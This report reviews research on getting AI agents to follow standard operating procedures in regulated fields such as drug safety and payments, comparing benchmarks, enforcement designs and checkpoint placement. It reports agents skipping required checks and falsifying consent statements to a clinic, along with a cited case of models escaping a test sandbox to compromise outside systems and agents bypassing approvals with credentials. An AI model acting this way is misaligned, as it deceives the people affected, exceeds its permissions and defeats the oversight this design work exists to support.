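
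That reversal is hard to interpret because SOP-Bench does not list which tools each task needs, and some tasks legitimately end early. Schabert and Peters tried to reconstruct the lists from correct whole-prompt runs and, separately, from correct stepwise runs. Each time, the other delivery method looked worse, by a similar amount. The reduction in ungrounded answers held under every definition for Ministral but depended on the definition for the three larger models.

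The finding about the whole prompt is more reliable. The adherence test is lenient, so runs that fail it have departed a long way from the procedure. If anything, the 31% to 49% on know-your-business understates the share of correct answers that were missing at least one prescribed check.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Stepwise delivery gives the model shorter instructions, hides later steps, and adds some guidance on each step, such as how to treat an empty result, and any of these could have helped. The results fit the explanation that an agent fails because nothing keeps track of its place in the procedure, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models handle short instructions better than long ones. Schabert and Peters suggest an experiment that would help separate the two, in which the agent receives the steps in pieces but may request any of them at any time.

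Part of the effect also follows directly from the design, since an agent that cannot see step 5 until it reports on step 4 has less opportunity to skip to the end. The agent could still have invented its reports, because the server moved on when the model reported an output, but the models mostly did call the tools.

The losses on branching procedures may also be partly due to measurement. Schabert and Peters derived the expected tools for the video classification and customer service procedures from correct whole-prompt runs, which favours the whole prompt. Without those two procedures, Ministral's gain in grounded success rises to 8.8 points and DeepSeek's to 5.0, and GLM and Kimi show no significant change. Some of the early loss in the customer service procedure came from the SOP, which led the agent to check whether a case needed escalation before checking whether it was already resolved.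 Swapping the two checks cut the loss in pilot runs from 14 points to 4.

Schabert and Peters found such defects by reading the stepwise traces and tested the corrected SOPs on the same tasks, so the corrections may suit stepwise delivery better than whole-prompt delivery. They also did not test closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which many companies would use.

### Wide procedures and deep ones

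Procedures can be difficult in different ways, and the older benchmarks help to separate these difficulties. The first version of *SOP-Bench*, released in June 2025, had about 1,800 tasks in ten fields. Nandi and colleagues generated its procedures with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had people check them. They made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant background and tools with similar names. Human experts wrote the procedures for the 2026 version, which appeared at a conference in August.

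The 2025 agents succeeded on 27% of tasks when they simply called tools, and on 48% when they alternated written reasoning with tool calls. When they had many more tools than a task needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. Those scores are now largely outdated. Schabert and Peters cite later results of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both with the reasoning method. The newer model, Sonnet, did worse, so an upgrade may not improve how a company's agent handles a particular SOP.

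Nandi and colleagues also point to a problem in real SOPs that no benchmark score measures. A patient registration procedure from a Texas university clinic tells staff to verify insurance in one step and again two steps later, without explaining how to verify it or why they must do so twice. Experienced staff already know this, but an agent has to guess, and might reasonably skip the second check as a repetition.

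Wang and colleagues studied the shape of procedures. Their 397 tasks come from 23 situations in which Meituan's staff were already using language models, such as taking restaurant bookings and sorting complaints. A wide procedure has few levels but many options at each, with an average of 58 possible end points. A deep one has a long chain of steps with branches. The models had no tools. They read the SOP and a conversation, then had to choose the right response or decision, so the benchmark tests only whether a model can identify the correct path through a written procedure.

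The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on, scored 46 out of 100 in 2025. It scored 64 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones. These scores overstate its accuracy because a wrong answer in the right format still earned 20 points. It got 132 of the 397 tasks fully right, and its score on wide procedures implies that it answered about 15% of those tasks correctly.

The models picked the wrong branch when a procedure had many options side by side, and skipped steps when it was deep. In both cases, they had trouble with rules that govern other rules. For example, when an SOP gave step 9 priority over step 3 and both applied, models often followed step 3 anyway. A drug safety SOP contains many such rules. Its special rule for reports from patient support programmes, for instance, may override the general one for phone calls.

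Wang and colleagues then simplified some tasks to find out what made them hard. In a procedure for clarifying bulk orders, they kept the whole SOP but asked about only one rule. Accuracy rose sharply, and removing the rest of the SOP improved it only a little more. The models could find the rule in a long document and apply it, but they struggled to apply many rules at once. This evidence comes from one scenario and three models, so it is suggestive at best.

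The models also did worse at arithmetic when it was part of a larger task. Claude Opus 4 correctly calculated how long a customer had waited for a reply 40% of the time within the full task and 90% of the time when asked the question alone. An agent that can count 15 days from day zero in a test may therefore still get the date wrong in the middle of a long case.

All of these scores are for models from 2025, and newer models would very likely do better. The distinction between shapes will probably hold for longer than the scores. It also complicates the case for stepwise delivery, which should help most with a long chain of steps and less with a choice among many branches.

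### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Models have improved quickly, but Schabert and Peters's results only partly support the expectation that the next one will follow an SOP without help. With the whole SOP in the prompt, adherence ranged from 76% for the small model to 95% for Kimi, and the average number of different sequences fell from 20 to about 7. More capable models are evidently better at reconstructing a procedure from text, but they were no less likely to bypass the know-your-business checks. The ungrounded share was 44% for Ministral and 48% for Kimi.

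Benchmarks from October and November 2026 cover stronger models, including closed ones. They report how often an agent reached the right outcome and how often it also met the requirements for how to reach it. They do not compare giving an agent the whole procedure at once with giving it one step at a time.

| Setting | Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
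| Payments | GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| Payments | Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Patient advocacy | Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Patient advocacy | GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Regulated customer service | GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| Regulated customer service | GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |

The payments results are the best evidence for optimism. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 long tasks built from the workflows of a large payments company, with 789 documents, some of them out of date. Software checks the whole run for breaches such as a transfer before approval. In one example, an account must always hold at least $20. If the agent pays out the full $60 and a refund later restores the balance, the run fails even though the final balance meets the minimum.

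Claude Opus 5 passed the process checks in 96% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 94.7%, compared with 18.7% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Whenever Opus 5 reached the goal, it did so validly. When the strongest models failed, they usually did not complete the task, which a reviewer can notice more easily than a hidden breach. They were also inconsistent. For example, GPT-6 Sol succeeded on all three attempts for only 40% of tasks.

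However, these checks accept any sequence of actions that breaks no stated requirement. They mainly test whether the agent obtained approvals, kept to limits and left protected records alone. An agent could pass them without following a prescribed list of steps, so a 96% pass rate here is not comparable with 96% adherence to an SOP.

The patient advocacy results are less encouraging. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turns 47 real cases into simulations in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by arranging a new walker. The agent has to contact insurers, clinics and suppliers, and needs the patient's consent before sharing information. Of 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. The share rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

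Opus 5 completed the most cases of the 14 models, but 36% of its completed runs broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Terra completed far fewer cases, but only 14% of its completed runs broke a rule. A company that chose its model by completion rate would have picked Opus 5, even though it broke rules more often than GPT-5.6 Terra.

In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Opus 5 asked for consent to contact the primary care office, and the patient agreed. Opus 5 then ticked a box on the consent form confirming that the patient had reviewed how to revoke consent, though it had never discussed this with him. Later it booked an appointment at a different clinic, passed on his date of birth and insurance number, and told the clinic that he had signed a consent for this. All 16 runs that reached the outcome in this case included the false statement on the form.

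The agents could open general guides to advocacy work, and in 76% of runs they opened the one that explains when to get consent. They still had a problem with permissions in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they did not open it. The agents chose whether to open the guide, so the comparison is not experimental, but it suggests that reading the rule helps only somewhat.

Runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for valid runs, so the agents were not breaking rules to save effort either. The same model also tended to miss the same permission each time it attempted a case. Such repeated errors are easier to look for once someone has found the first one, but rerunning the agent and comparing the answers will not expose them.

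*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between reaching the right outcome and following the required process. The researchers tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but reached it and also met the process requirements in only 14%. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction at a bank that wants such complaints confirmed in writing. US rules require the bank to tell the customer this and give the address to write to. An agent can file the same dispute whether or not it gives the customer this information.

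The test is strict because one missed requirement fails the run. A language model judged many of the requirements, and software engineers rather than lawyers reviewed how the benchmark translated the law. The judge does not seem to have been too harsh. An expert who also assessed 120 runs agreed with 95% of the judge's fail verdicts but only 70% of its pass verdicts. The developers had used those runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones. The models tested were older than Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol.

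Other studies from 2026 also found that agents departed from procedure. Cao and colleagues examined three models on airline and retail tasks and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. GPT-5 had the lowest rate. Their definition of a violation is broad and includes misstating a policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered. They read all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 95%. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks, five times each, and none reached very high compliance. Agents repeatedly changed records too early, although Qwen3.6 never did so in two of the fields. In public service tasks, *Read and Ignore* (2026) found that agents with discretion tended to read the records and then do nothing, whereas agents with direct instructions acted without reading them.

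In the payments tasks, the best models now seldom break an explicit limit or act without a required approval, while small models do so constantly. But the data do not show that stronger models reliably complete every required step, particularly in long cases where nothing stops them if they miss one. Even a 4% failure rate would mean 400 faulty runs in 10,000, and a company could not identify them from the answers alone.

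Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route through each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models could evidently follow a plan made for the particular case, but they had much more trouble turning general guidance into such a plan, which is what an agent must do when it receives only an SOP. A company can rarely write out the correct route for each case in advance, because working it out is a large part of the job it wants the agent to do.

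## Ways to make the agent follow the process

A company can change what the model reads, which Schabert and Peters call the advisory approach, but the model still chooses the order of its actions. In the approach they call enforced, software outside the model decides part of what happens and controls that order.

Suppose that on 4 May a pharmacist emails the company that makes a blood pressure tablet to report that the skin of a customer taking it turned yellow. The email doesn't give the customer's age, sex or initials, so the report lacks an identifiable patient and does not yet qualify as an individual case safety report. The company's standard operating procedure tells staff to ask the pharmacist for the missing detail and submit the report only once they have an answer. An agent could close the case without asking, or state that it has asked when it has not. It could also enter the patient's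 age group as "adult", because most people who take the tablet are adults, and submit the report.

| Design | Who picks the next step | What happens with the pharmacist's email | What the company can rely on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearer instructions | The model | The prompt lists the details that identify a patient and orders a query if all are missing | Nothing |
| Retrieved rules | The model | A search adds the rule on missing patients to the prompt | The rule has an approved source, if the search finds it |
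| Step server | The server | The agent looks for patient details, reports, and only then learns what to do next | The agent receives the steps in order |
| Workflow engine | The engine | The agent answers one question about the email, and the engine routes the case | No case skips a step or leaves the drawn paths |
| Tool-call check | The model, unless the check refuses | The agent works freely, but software blocks the submission while the patient field is empty | No submission breaks the coded rule |

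The tool-call check is hard to place on this scale because it leaves the agent free to choose its route and intervenes only when the agent attempts a risky action, but the agent cannot override it.

### Clearer instructions

A rewritten SOP might replace "Confirm that the report is valid" with specific instructions: look for an age, sex or initials; if there are none, call a named tool that sends a query; and never call the submission tool before the answer arrives. Schabert and Peters measured a large gain in accuracy from this kind of rewriting, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, so it is a sensible first step.

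Most of the effort goes into writing and maintaining the procedures. During pilot runs, Schabert and Peters found wrong tool names, faulty branching and similar defects in four of the procedures they had rewritten. A regulated company would also have to keep two versions of one approved document consistent. The model can still fail to follow the new text, and if it enters "adult" anyway, nothing stops the submission.

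### Rules retrieved during the run

Software can also store the company's rules separately and add the ones a case needs to the prompt. *A Step Towards Cognitive Automation* (Kaltenpoth, Skolik and colleagues, 2025) uses process rules, which are semi-structured statements derived from process diagrams or written descriptions. A follow-up, *A modular large language model agent architecture* (Skolik, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), has one agent write the process description and another carry it out. It tests this on a real meter-to-cash process, in which a utility turns meter readings into payments, and compares the agents with a conventional bot that repeats scripted steps.

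*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann et al., 2026) says this line of work shows that agents execute processes more reliably when they are given rules retrieved from a standard operating procedure (SOP). But comparing such an agent with a scripted bot cannot show whether retrieving rules works better than putting the whole SOP in the prompt.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues extend the idea to a whole company. Their organisational memory divides policies and SOPs into "process atoms". Each atom holds a single rule with its source, the situations it applies to, the action it requires and the reason for it. An atom for the pharmacist's email would apply to any report without an identifiable patient and require a query to the reporter. Software extracts the atoms and flags conflicts between them, and a human expert approves each change. If the company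 lowers a limit from €250 to €100, one edit updates every agent that uses the memory.

They tested the memory with an agent that handles purchase requests in a fictional company. The company had nine documents containing 11 purchasing rules, and four were distractors. The agent received each of ten requests four times and had to create a correct order or refuse. One baseline had no company rules, and the other used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the documents for the passages most similar to the request.

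| What the agent could consult | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Correct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Passages found by similarity (RAG) | 70% | 80% |
| Organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

RAG failed mainly on rules that apply to everything. When an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the agent placed the order, even though a finance policy requires a cost centre for every purchase. That policy does not mention notebooks, so the search did not find it. Drug safety has many general rules of this kind. For example, the instruction to avoid inferences shares little wording with a pharmacist's email about yellow skin.

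The experiment is small. With GPT-4.1, the agent with the memory got 35 of 40 runs right and the RAG agent got 28, but those 40 runs repeat only ten requests. The RAG agent saw only five passages of about 600 characters, so retrieving more text might have narrowed the gap. Kirchdorfer and colleagues, who work for the process software company SAP Signavio, also did not test an agent with all nine documents in its prompt, because that would not scale to a large enterprise. That is a fair reason for a company with thousands of documents, but a safety department with one SOP would want that comparison.

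Most of the memory's remaining errors were refusals of legitimate requests, which Kirchdorfer and colleagues traced to an overly broad atom. A similar mistake in drug safety could make an agent hold reports it should submit. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also acknowledge that the memory informs agents without formally constraining them, so an agent can retrieve the right rule and still break it.

### A server that releases one step at a time

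With a step server, the agent has to ask for each instruction. The first might be to list every detail about the patient in the pharmacist's email. After the agent reports an empty list, the server releases the instruction to send the query.

Each report is a structured record of the step's inputs and outputs, and together the reports form a log of the run. Schabert and Peters consider this log a main benefit of stepwise delivery for capable models, which gained little or no accuracy from it. The log also shows where a run went wrong. They used it to repair a defect in one SOP in under a minute, though a regulated company would need much longer to get the corrected text approved.

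The server guarantees only the order of the instructions. An agent that reports "query sent" will get the next step even if it never sent the email. A company could prevent this by having the server check the trace for the email before giving the next step. The other drawbacks are the higher cost per run and the losses on branching procedures.

### A workflow engine that calls the agent inside a step

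A workflow engine runs the process and calls the agent at steps that need reading, writing or judgement. Companies usually draw the process in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard for flowcharts that software can execute. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes SemTalk, a system that turns these diagrams into running workflows in which agents handle the steps that need flexible reasoning. People and ordinary software can carry out the other steps.

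The engine would prompt the agent to check whether the pharmacist's email identifies a patient, and would accept only "no" or a "yes" that includes the relevant words from the email. If the answer is "no", the engine would send a standard query, set a reminder and hold the case. The agent would never have access to the submission tool.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) recommends this design for pharmaceutical quality management, where staff investigate problems such as contaminated raw materials. In its version, software also checks the form of each answer. An agent that rates the severity of a problem must choose minor, major or critical, and a "critical" rating must trigger a notification to the authorities. If an answer breaks a rule, the software returns it to the agent and identifies the rule.

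Compliance by construction means that the process cannot run in the wrong order, skip a mandatory step or proceed without an approval. The process model can also prevent whoever investigates a problem from approving the remedy. Rombach and colleagues argue that monitoring alone is too weak for high-risk work, because a violation is a regulatory finding even if the company detects it afterwards.

The engine cannot judge whether "minor" was the right rating. Rombach and colleagues point out that companies built workflow engines for people, whose judgement they trusted, and for scripts, whose output they could easily verify. A language model is neither. If the agent wrongly answers that the email identifies a patient, the engine will carry out every later step correctly on a report that should have waited. Software can easily check that an answer is one of three permitted words, but this finds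 few errors. A check that the remedy addresses the root cause would find many more, but it needs the same kind of judgement the company is trying to verify.

Rombach and colleagues present their proposal in a position paper and say that the feasibility of the full proposal remains to be shown. The guarantee that steps happen in the right order is less speculative, since conventional engines have enforced step order for decades. To get this guarantee, a company needs to keep a formal process model up to date. Drug manufacturers often have such a model, but Rombach and colleagues concede that the added complexity may not be worthwhile for low-risk work.

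Engines also handle unexpected situations poorly. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes a conventional process model as a closed world. If the designer did not draw a path for a situation, the engine can only report an error and escalate.

### Checks that refuse a tool call

A tool-call check is a small program that runs after the agent requests an action and before the tool carries it out. If the agent tries to submit the pharmacist's report, the program finds no patient in the case record, blocks the submission and returns the reason. The agent can then send the query and try again later. Researchers often call these programs gates, although no person takes part.

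*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes preconditions written as a few lines of code, such as a test of whether the user has confirmed a plan. These tests read the recorded state of the run, so an agent cannot get past them by rewording its request. A related check blocked calls to tools that were unavailable at that moment, and it intervened on 2.3% of turns. In 78% of those cases, the model chose an available tool on its next turn, and in the rest it asked the user for clarification. An agent that processes safety reports overnight may have no user to ask, so the company has to decide who receives such questions.

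*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested checks on simulated airline customer service. One check verified that a booking was eligible for cancellation, and another verified that the agent had read a record before changing it. The checks prevented a meaningful share of the failures in which an agent left wrong data without an error message. They also helped on a separate replication set.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared three agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three were supposed to complete a verification before changing any data. The first could use every tool at any time. For the second, software inferred which phase the task had reached and offered only the tools for that phase. The third could also use every tool at any time, but a check refused any change before verification.

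| Agent | Changes made before verification | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice of tools | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Tools restricted by phase | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Free choice plus the check | 0% (0 of 467) | 49.0% |

The check eliminated the violations without a measurable loss of task success. The phase restrictions more than halved task success and prevented no violations, apparently because they relied on inferring the phase instead of testing the action itself. The results cover one model on one set of tasks, and a better-designed sequence of phases might have reduced task success less. Still, they suggest that a company can enforce a hard limit without prescribing every step.

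A check enforces only the rules somebody has coded. If the agent makes up an age group and enters "adult", the patient field is no longer empty and the submission goes through. The company could require the agent to copy the words that describe the patient from the email, and have the program confirm that the email contains them. This check would catch the invented age group, but it would still accept "aged 45" from a sentence in which the pharmacist was describing herself.

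Refusals also cannot make an agent act. An agent that neither sends the query nor tries to submit the report breaks no coded rule, and the report could sit for months. An engine with a reminder handles this better, which is a good reason to combine it with refusals.

### Framed autonomy

In their manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues propose a more general way to divide control, which they call framed autonomy. The organisation sets a frame of obligations, permissions and prohibitions for a type of agent, a process or the whole organisation. The agent must stay within the frame but otherwise chooses how to reach its goal.

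One example is a university agent that must reject assignments submitted after the deadline. A conventional process would require it to look up the student, record the details in a database, and then send an email. A frame could replace these three steps with one rule that the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could send the email before or after updating the database.

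For the pharmacist's email, the frame might forbid the agent from inferring missing details or submitting a report without an identifiable patient, and require it to ask the reporter for the missing information. The agent could decide how to word the question and whether to look for related reports first. The agent cannot change these limits, although the organisation can.

An agent that knew only these rules could obey them and still handle the case badly. With process awareness, it could also recognise that the case is waiting for the pharmacist, that the reporting deadline has not started, and that the reply must go through the validity check again.

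Calvanese and colleagues describe their manifesto mainly as a call for further research. They deliberately leave the implementation open, and nobody has tested the manifesto as a system. The problems they leave unsolved include how to write frames down and how to ensure that agents comply with them.

Fournier and Limonad, who also contributed to the manifesto, have built CUGA FLO, software they present as the manifesto's first implementation. A workflow engine runs the process and calls agents to carry out tasks or choose branches. At marked points between steps, another agent can recommend changing the route, such as by skipping a step or ending the case. Each agent works under a written policy, and the company lists separately which interventions it permits.

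In the demonstration, a loan applicant has a credit score of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.6, so the process is heading for approval. An agent then reads a policy stating that this applicant is under a regulatory restriction, and it redirects the case to rejection. The example shows that the parts work together, but there is no benchmark or comparison. Because the policy identifies the applicant by number, a line of ordinary code could have done the same job more cheaply and without the risk of misreading.

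Fournier and Limonad acknowledge that each such intervention point adds a model call and a delay, that policies may conflict, and that their software cannot ensure that an agent's reasoning follows its policy. Policy edits affect running cases immediately, so in regulated work the company would have to approve them beforehand. If an agent recommends a prohibited intervention, the software substitutes a default action. Fournier and Limonad suggest continuing the process by default, but for a drug safety report or a bank account, holding the case would usually be safer.

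### Fixed paths and unusual cases

Fixed paths make runs predictable. A supervisor knows in advance which steps a case will go through, and an auditor can compare every record with the same sequence. The main objection is that the software will also repeat any mistake in the SOP. Schabert and Peters accept this and compare it with research on people, which found that strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist.

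Suppose the company's SOP is out of date and recognises a patient only by name or initials. A report about "a 58-year-old woman" would count as incomplete, and the engine would hold every such report, possibly past its deadline. An agent with more freedom that knew the current guideline might submit some of them on time. But it would be departing from an approved procedure, probably inconsistently, and the company might not discover that its SOP was wrong. With the engine, the held reports would at least pile up, and somebody could notice.

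Unusual cases are a stronger argument for autonomy. On 7 May, before the pharmacist replies, a hospital doctor reports that a 58-year-old woman has liver failure and mentions where she bought the tablets. If the process looks for duplicates only among reports that have passed the validity check, it will not connect the doctor's report to the pharmacist's, and the company may later submit two reports on the same patient. An agent that could search more widely might link them through the pharmacy. Fournier and Limonad argue that many business processes have a long tail of rare variants, which staff now handle outside the automated system. Calvanese and colleagues warn that overly rigid limits make an agent less able to adapt.

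*Agentic Business Process Management: Practitioner Perspectives on Agent Governance in Business Processes* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who work in process management and automation. They expected agents to save time, improve data quality, enforce compliance rules and handle more work without a matching increase in staff. They worried about biased or opaque decisions, over-reliance, cyberattacks, job losses and agents that exceed their authority.

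Participants recommended letting companies adjust an agent's autonomy, with more freedom for low-risk tasks such as preparing data and human oversight of critical decisions. One participant said that an agent should not "make changes in source systems or install new apps autonomously". Participants also suggested starting with simple tasks and giving the agent more freedom as trust grows.

None of the 22 interviewees had practical experience with agentic AI, and only ten knew the term. Most came from selected multinational companies. The interviews are therefore useful evidence of what such companies hope for and fear, but they do not show whether agents meet those expectations. The expectation of better compliance in particular looks optimistic, because agents often skip steps when given only instructions.

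For regulated work, the argument for fixing the mandatory steps is stronger than the argument for leaving them to the agent, because the company has to show that each step took place and can correct a faulty SOP once for all cases. Some of the work within a step can still be left to the agent. It can search freely for related reports and draft the question to the pharmacist in its own words, as long as a tool-call check guards the submission. The engine also needs a path for cases that fit no other path, where the agent can describe the problem and pass it to a person.

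## Deciding where to put the checkpoints

Software can make an agent carry out the mandatory steps, but the company still has to decide where a person reviews the work. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting software services, and found that designers mostly link a language model's output directly to an action in another service, with no explicit human review in between. The findings come from the workflow files, so they don't show how the systems behave in use.

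To place its checkpoints, a company can first list every step of the procedure, then rate how much harm an unreviewed mistake at each step could do. It can then choose where each checkpoint goes and whether every case stops there or only some. Where the law already requires human intervention, as the EU's anti-money-laundering rules will for decisions on bank customers, the company can choose only where the checkpoint goes.

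The list has to include the steps that end a case, which are easy to forget because they produce no document. An agent that closes a phone call as "not an adverse reaction" has made a decision, even though no one receives anything to review.

The rating comes before any human review is considered, because a planned review can make almost any step look safe. If a company counts on its physician to catch wrong seriousness classifications, it will rate the classification step as low-risk and then see little reason to test whether the physician catches them.

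### The VITAL framework

The most detailed method for such a rating comes from Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*. They work mainly at the drug company AstraZeneca, the clinical research company IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA. VITAL is a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials, that is, for producing documented evidence that an agent behaves acceptably in a particular use. It has four layers:

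- **Frame** the context and risk. The company writes down who will use the agent, for what, with which data, which actions are off limits, and when the agent must escalate.
- **Establish** eight basic controls, such as minimal tool permissions, a register of approved data sources and logs that let someone reconstruct a run.
- **Validate** behaviour in five areas: planning, tool use, retrieval of information, coordination between agents, and interaction with people. The tests cover the trace as well as the final output.
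- **Document** the evidence in ten categories, in more depth where the risk is higher.

The score is part of the first layer. It starts from a base risk, A, which rises with the agent's autonomy on a ten-level scale. Burugupalli and colleagues illustrate the levels with clinical trials, and the examples below apply the same levels to drug safety.

| Level | What the agent does | Example in drug safety |
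| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Retrieves information | Finds the liver warnings in a product label |
| 2 | Summarises | Condenses a hospital letter |
| 3 | Points out patterns | Notes that liver reports doubled this month |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Calculates a due date from day zero |
| 5 | Recommends | Proposes a MedDRA code |
| 6 | Recommends using context | Suggests which incomplete reports to chase first, given deadlines and staffing |
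| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends a standard query to a pharmacist |
| 8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Pursues missing information until a case is complete |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Divides reviewers' time between speed and thoroughness |
| 10 | Changes its own behaviour | Revises its sorting criteria from past decisions |

The company then multiplies the base risk by three factors:

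R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Reversibility is 1.0 if people can easily detect and undo a mistake, 1.25 if they partly can, and 1.5 if doing so is difficult. Transparency uses the same three values, from 1.0 if a reviewer can fully reconstruct a run to 1.5 if the run is hard to explain or contest. Patient impact is 1.0 if there is none, 1.25 if it is indirect, 1.5 if the agent affects who may join a trial, and 3.0 for direct care or a safety-critical action. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and anything above 35 is critical. Minimum ratings also apply, so that a danger to patients is not rated too low because the score is modest. For instance, if patient impact is 3.0, the rating is at least very high, and it is critical if the agent can act at level 7 or above.

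In its guide to designing agents for regulated settings, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) stresses that whether an action can be reversed does not depend on who authorises it. For example, a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

Levels 5 and 6 of the ladder don't fit well with rating the risk before review. At those levels a person makes the decision by definition, so the score already includes some human involvement. A company can avoid this problem by using those levels only where the agent is technically unable to act on its own recommendation.

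### What the agent's credentials would let it do

Burugupalli and colleagues distinguish an agent's nominal autonomy, which is what it is meant to do in the workflow, from its effective autonomy. Effective autonomy is everything the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed or an attacker interfered. The base risk should reflect effective autonomy.

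An agent that proposes MedDRA codes is nominally at level 5. If its safety database account can also submit reports, it is effectively at level 7 or higher, because a misread instruction could lead it to submit one. Burugupalli and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which models in an internal OpenAI test exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

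An agent that holds the right credentials can also bypass a checkpoint. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which studies approvals in workflows built on language models, warns that an agent can call the interface for an irreversible action itself unless the workflow confines the credential to a component that checks for approval first. So the company should give the coding agent an account without submission rights before it considers adding a reviewer. This restriction brings the base risk back to 5 and still works when the reviewer is tired.

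### The evidence behind VITAL

VITAL draws on 113 documents, a comparison of existing regulations and standards, and interviews with 18 specialists in early 2026. The interviewees argued that checking outputs in isolation is not enough and that oversight should increase with risk. The documents are of limited help with checkpoints because only five dealt with the limits of autonomy and approval gates, while 98 dealt with models that change over time.

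Burugupalli and colleagues applied the score to four uses. The first two in the table are real AstraZeneca systems and the other two are illustrations. The researchers also recalculated the scores with multipliers closer together in value.

| Use | Score | Rating | With closer multipliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 8 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10.0 | High | 8.8, moderate |
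| Ranking hospitals as trial sites | 5.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 1.0 = 6.9 | Moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Proposing remedies for slow recruitment | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | 17.6, high |

Three of the four ratings dropped a category, although the same uses still had the highest and lowest scores. The multipliers are illustrative, as Burugupalli and colleagues say, and not derived from data, so the score is more useful for ranking a company's own steps than for deciding whether a step is "high" in absolute terms.

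VITAL is a well-organised way to make and record a judgement, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors. Its developers plan to evaluate it for 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. They may measure whether independent assessors give the same rating and what share of known failures the tests detect.

### Five positions for a checkpoint

A person can approve the agent's plan, review an intermediate result, approve an action that is hard to undo, review the final output, or examine a sample of cases afterwards. These checkpoints differ in which of the four kinds of error they can expose.

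| Position | Wrong fact | Skipped step | Omission that leaves no mark | Wrong assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of the plan | No, the agent has not written anything yet | Only if the plan lacks the step | No | If the plan states it |
| Review of an intermediate result | Yes, with the source | Yes, up to that point, with the trace | Often, since there is less source material to read | Yes, if the result includes its premise |
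| Approval before an irreversible action | In the details of the action | Yes, with the trace | Seldom | Seldom, unless the screen shows the premise |
| Review of the final output | Yes, with the source | No, unless the reviewer also gets the trace | Only by rereading all the sources | Seldom |
| Sampling afterwards | In the sampled cases | In the sampled cases, with the trace | Yes, even in cases the agent discarded | Yes, especially if it recurs across cases |

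These entries follow from what a reviewer could see at each point. They are upper limits, because real reviewers also miss some of what they can see.

At the bank checking the kitchen equipment importer, the agent might propose to look up the direct shareholders, screen them against the sanctions lists and write a summary. A compliance officer who reads this plan can notice that it stops at the first layer of ownership and would never reach the man behind the holding company. But if a plan includes screening all three siblings, approving it provides no evidence that the agent later does so. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise warn that a gate too early in the workflow gives little control over what the agent does next.

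If the officer reviews the ownership chart beside the register extracts, they can see the gap behind the holding company before the screening and the risk rating rely on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested such early checks in a simulation, with software instead of people doing the checking. Four agents passed work along a chain. Without any checks, 60.7% of errors survived to the end. Checking the numbers only after the last agent left 58.4%, while the same check after every hand-off left 16.2%. The first hand-off check caught 75.4% of errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

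The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the check at the end could detect an error but not get it corrected. A human reviewer at the end can send the case back. In the experiment, later agents also did not always adopt a correction that came with their input, and the paper recommends giving them the right value explicitly. The same probably applies to human corrections. If an officer finds that an owner is missing, the workflow should add the owner to the chart, since the agent may ignore a comment in the margin.

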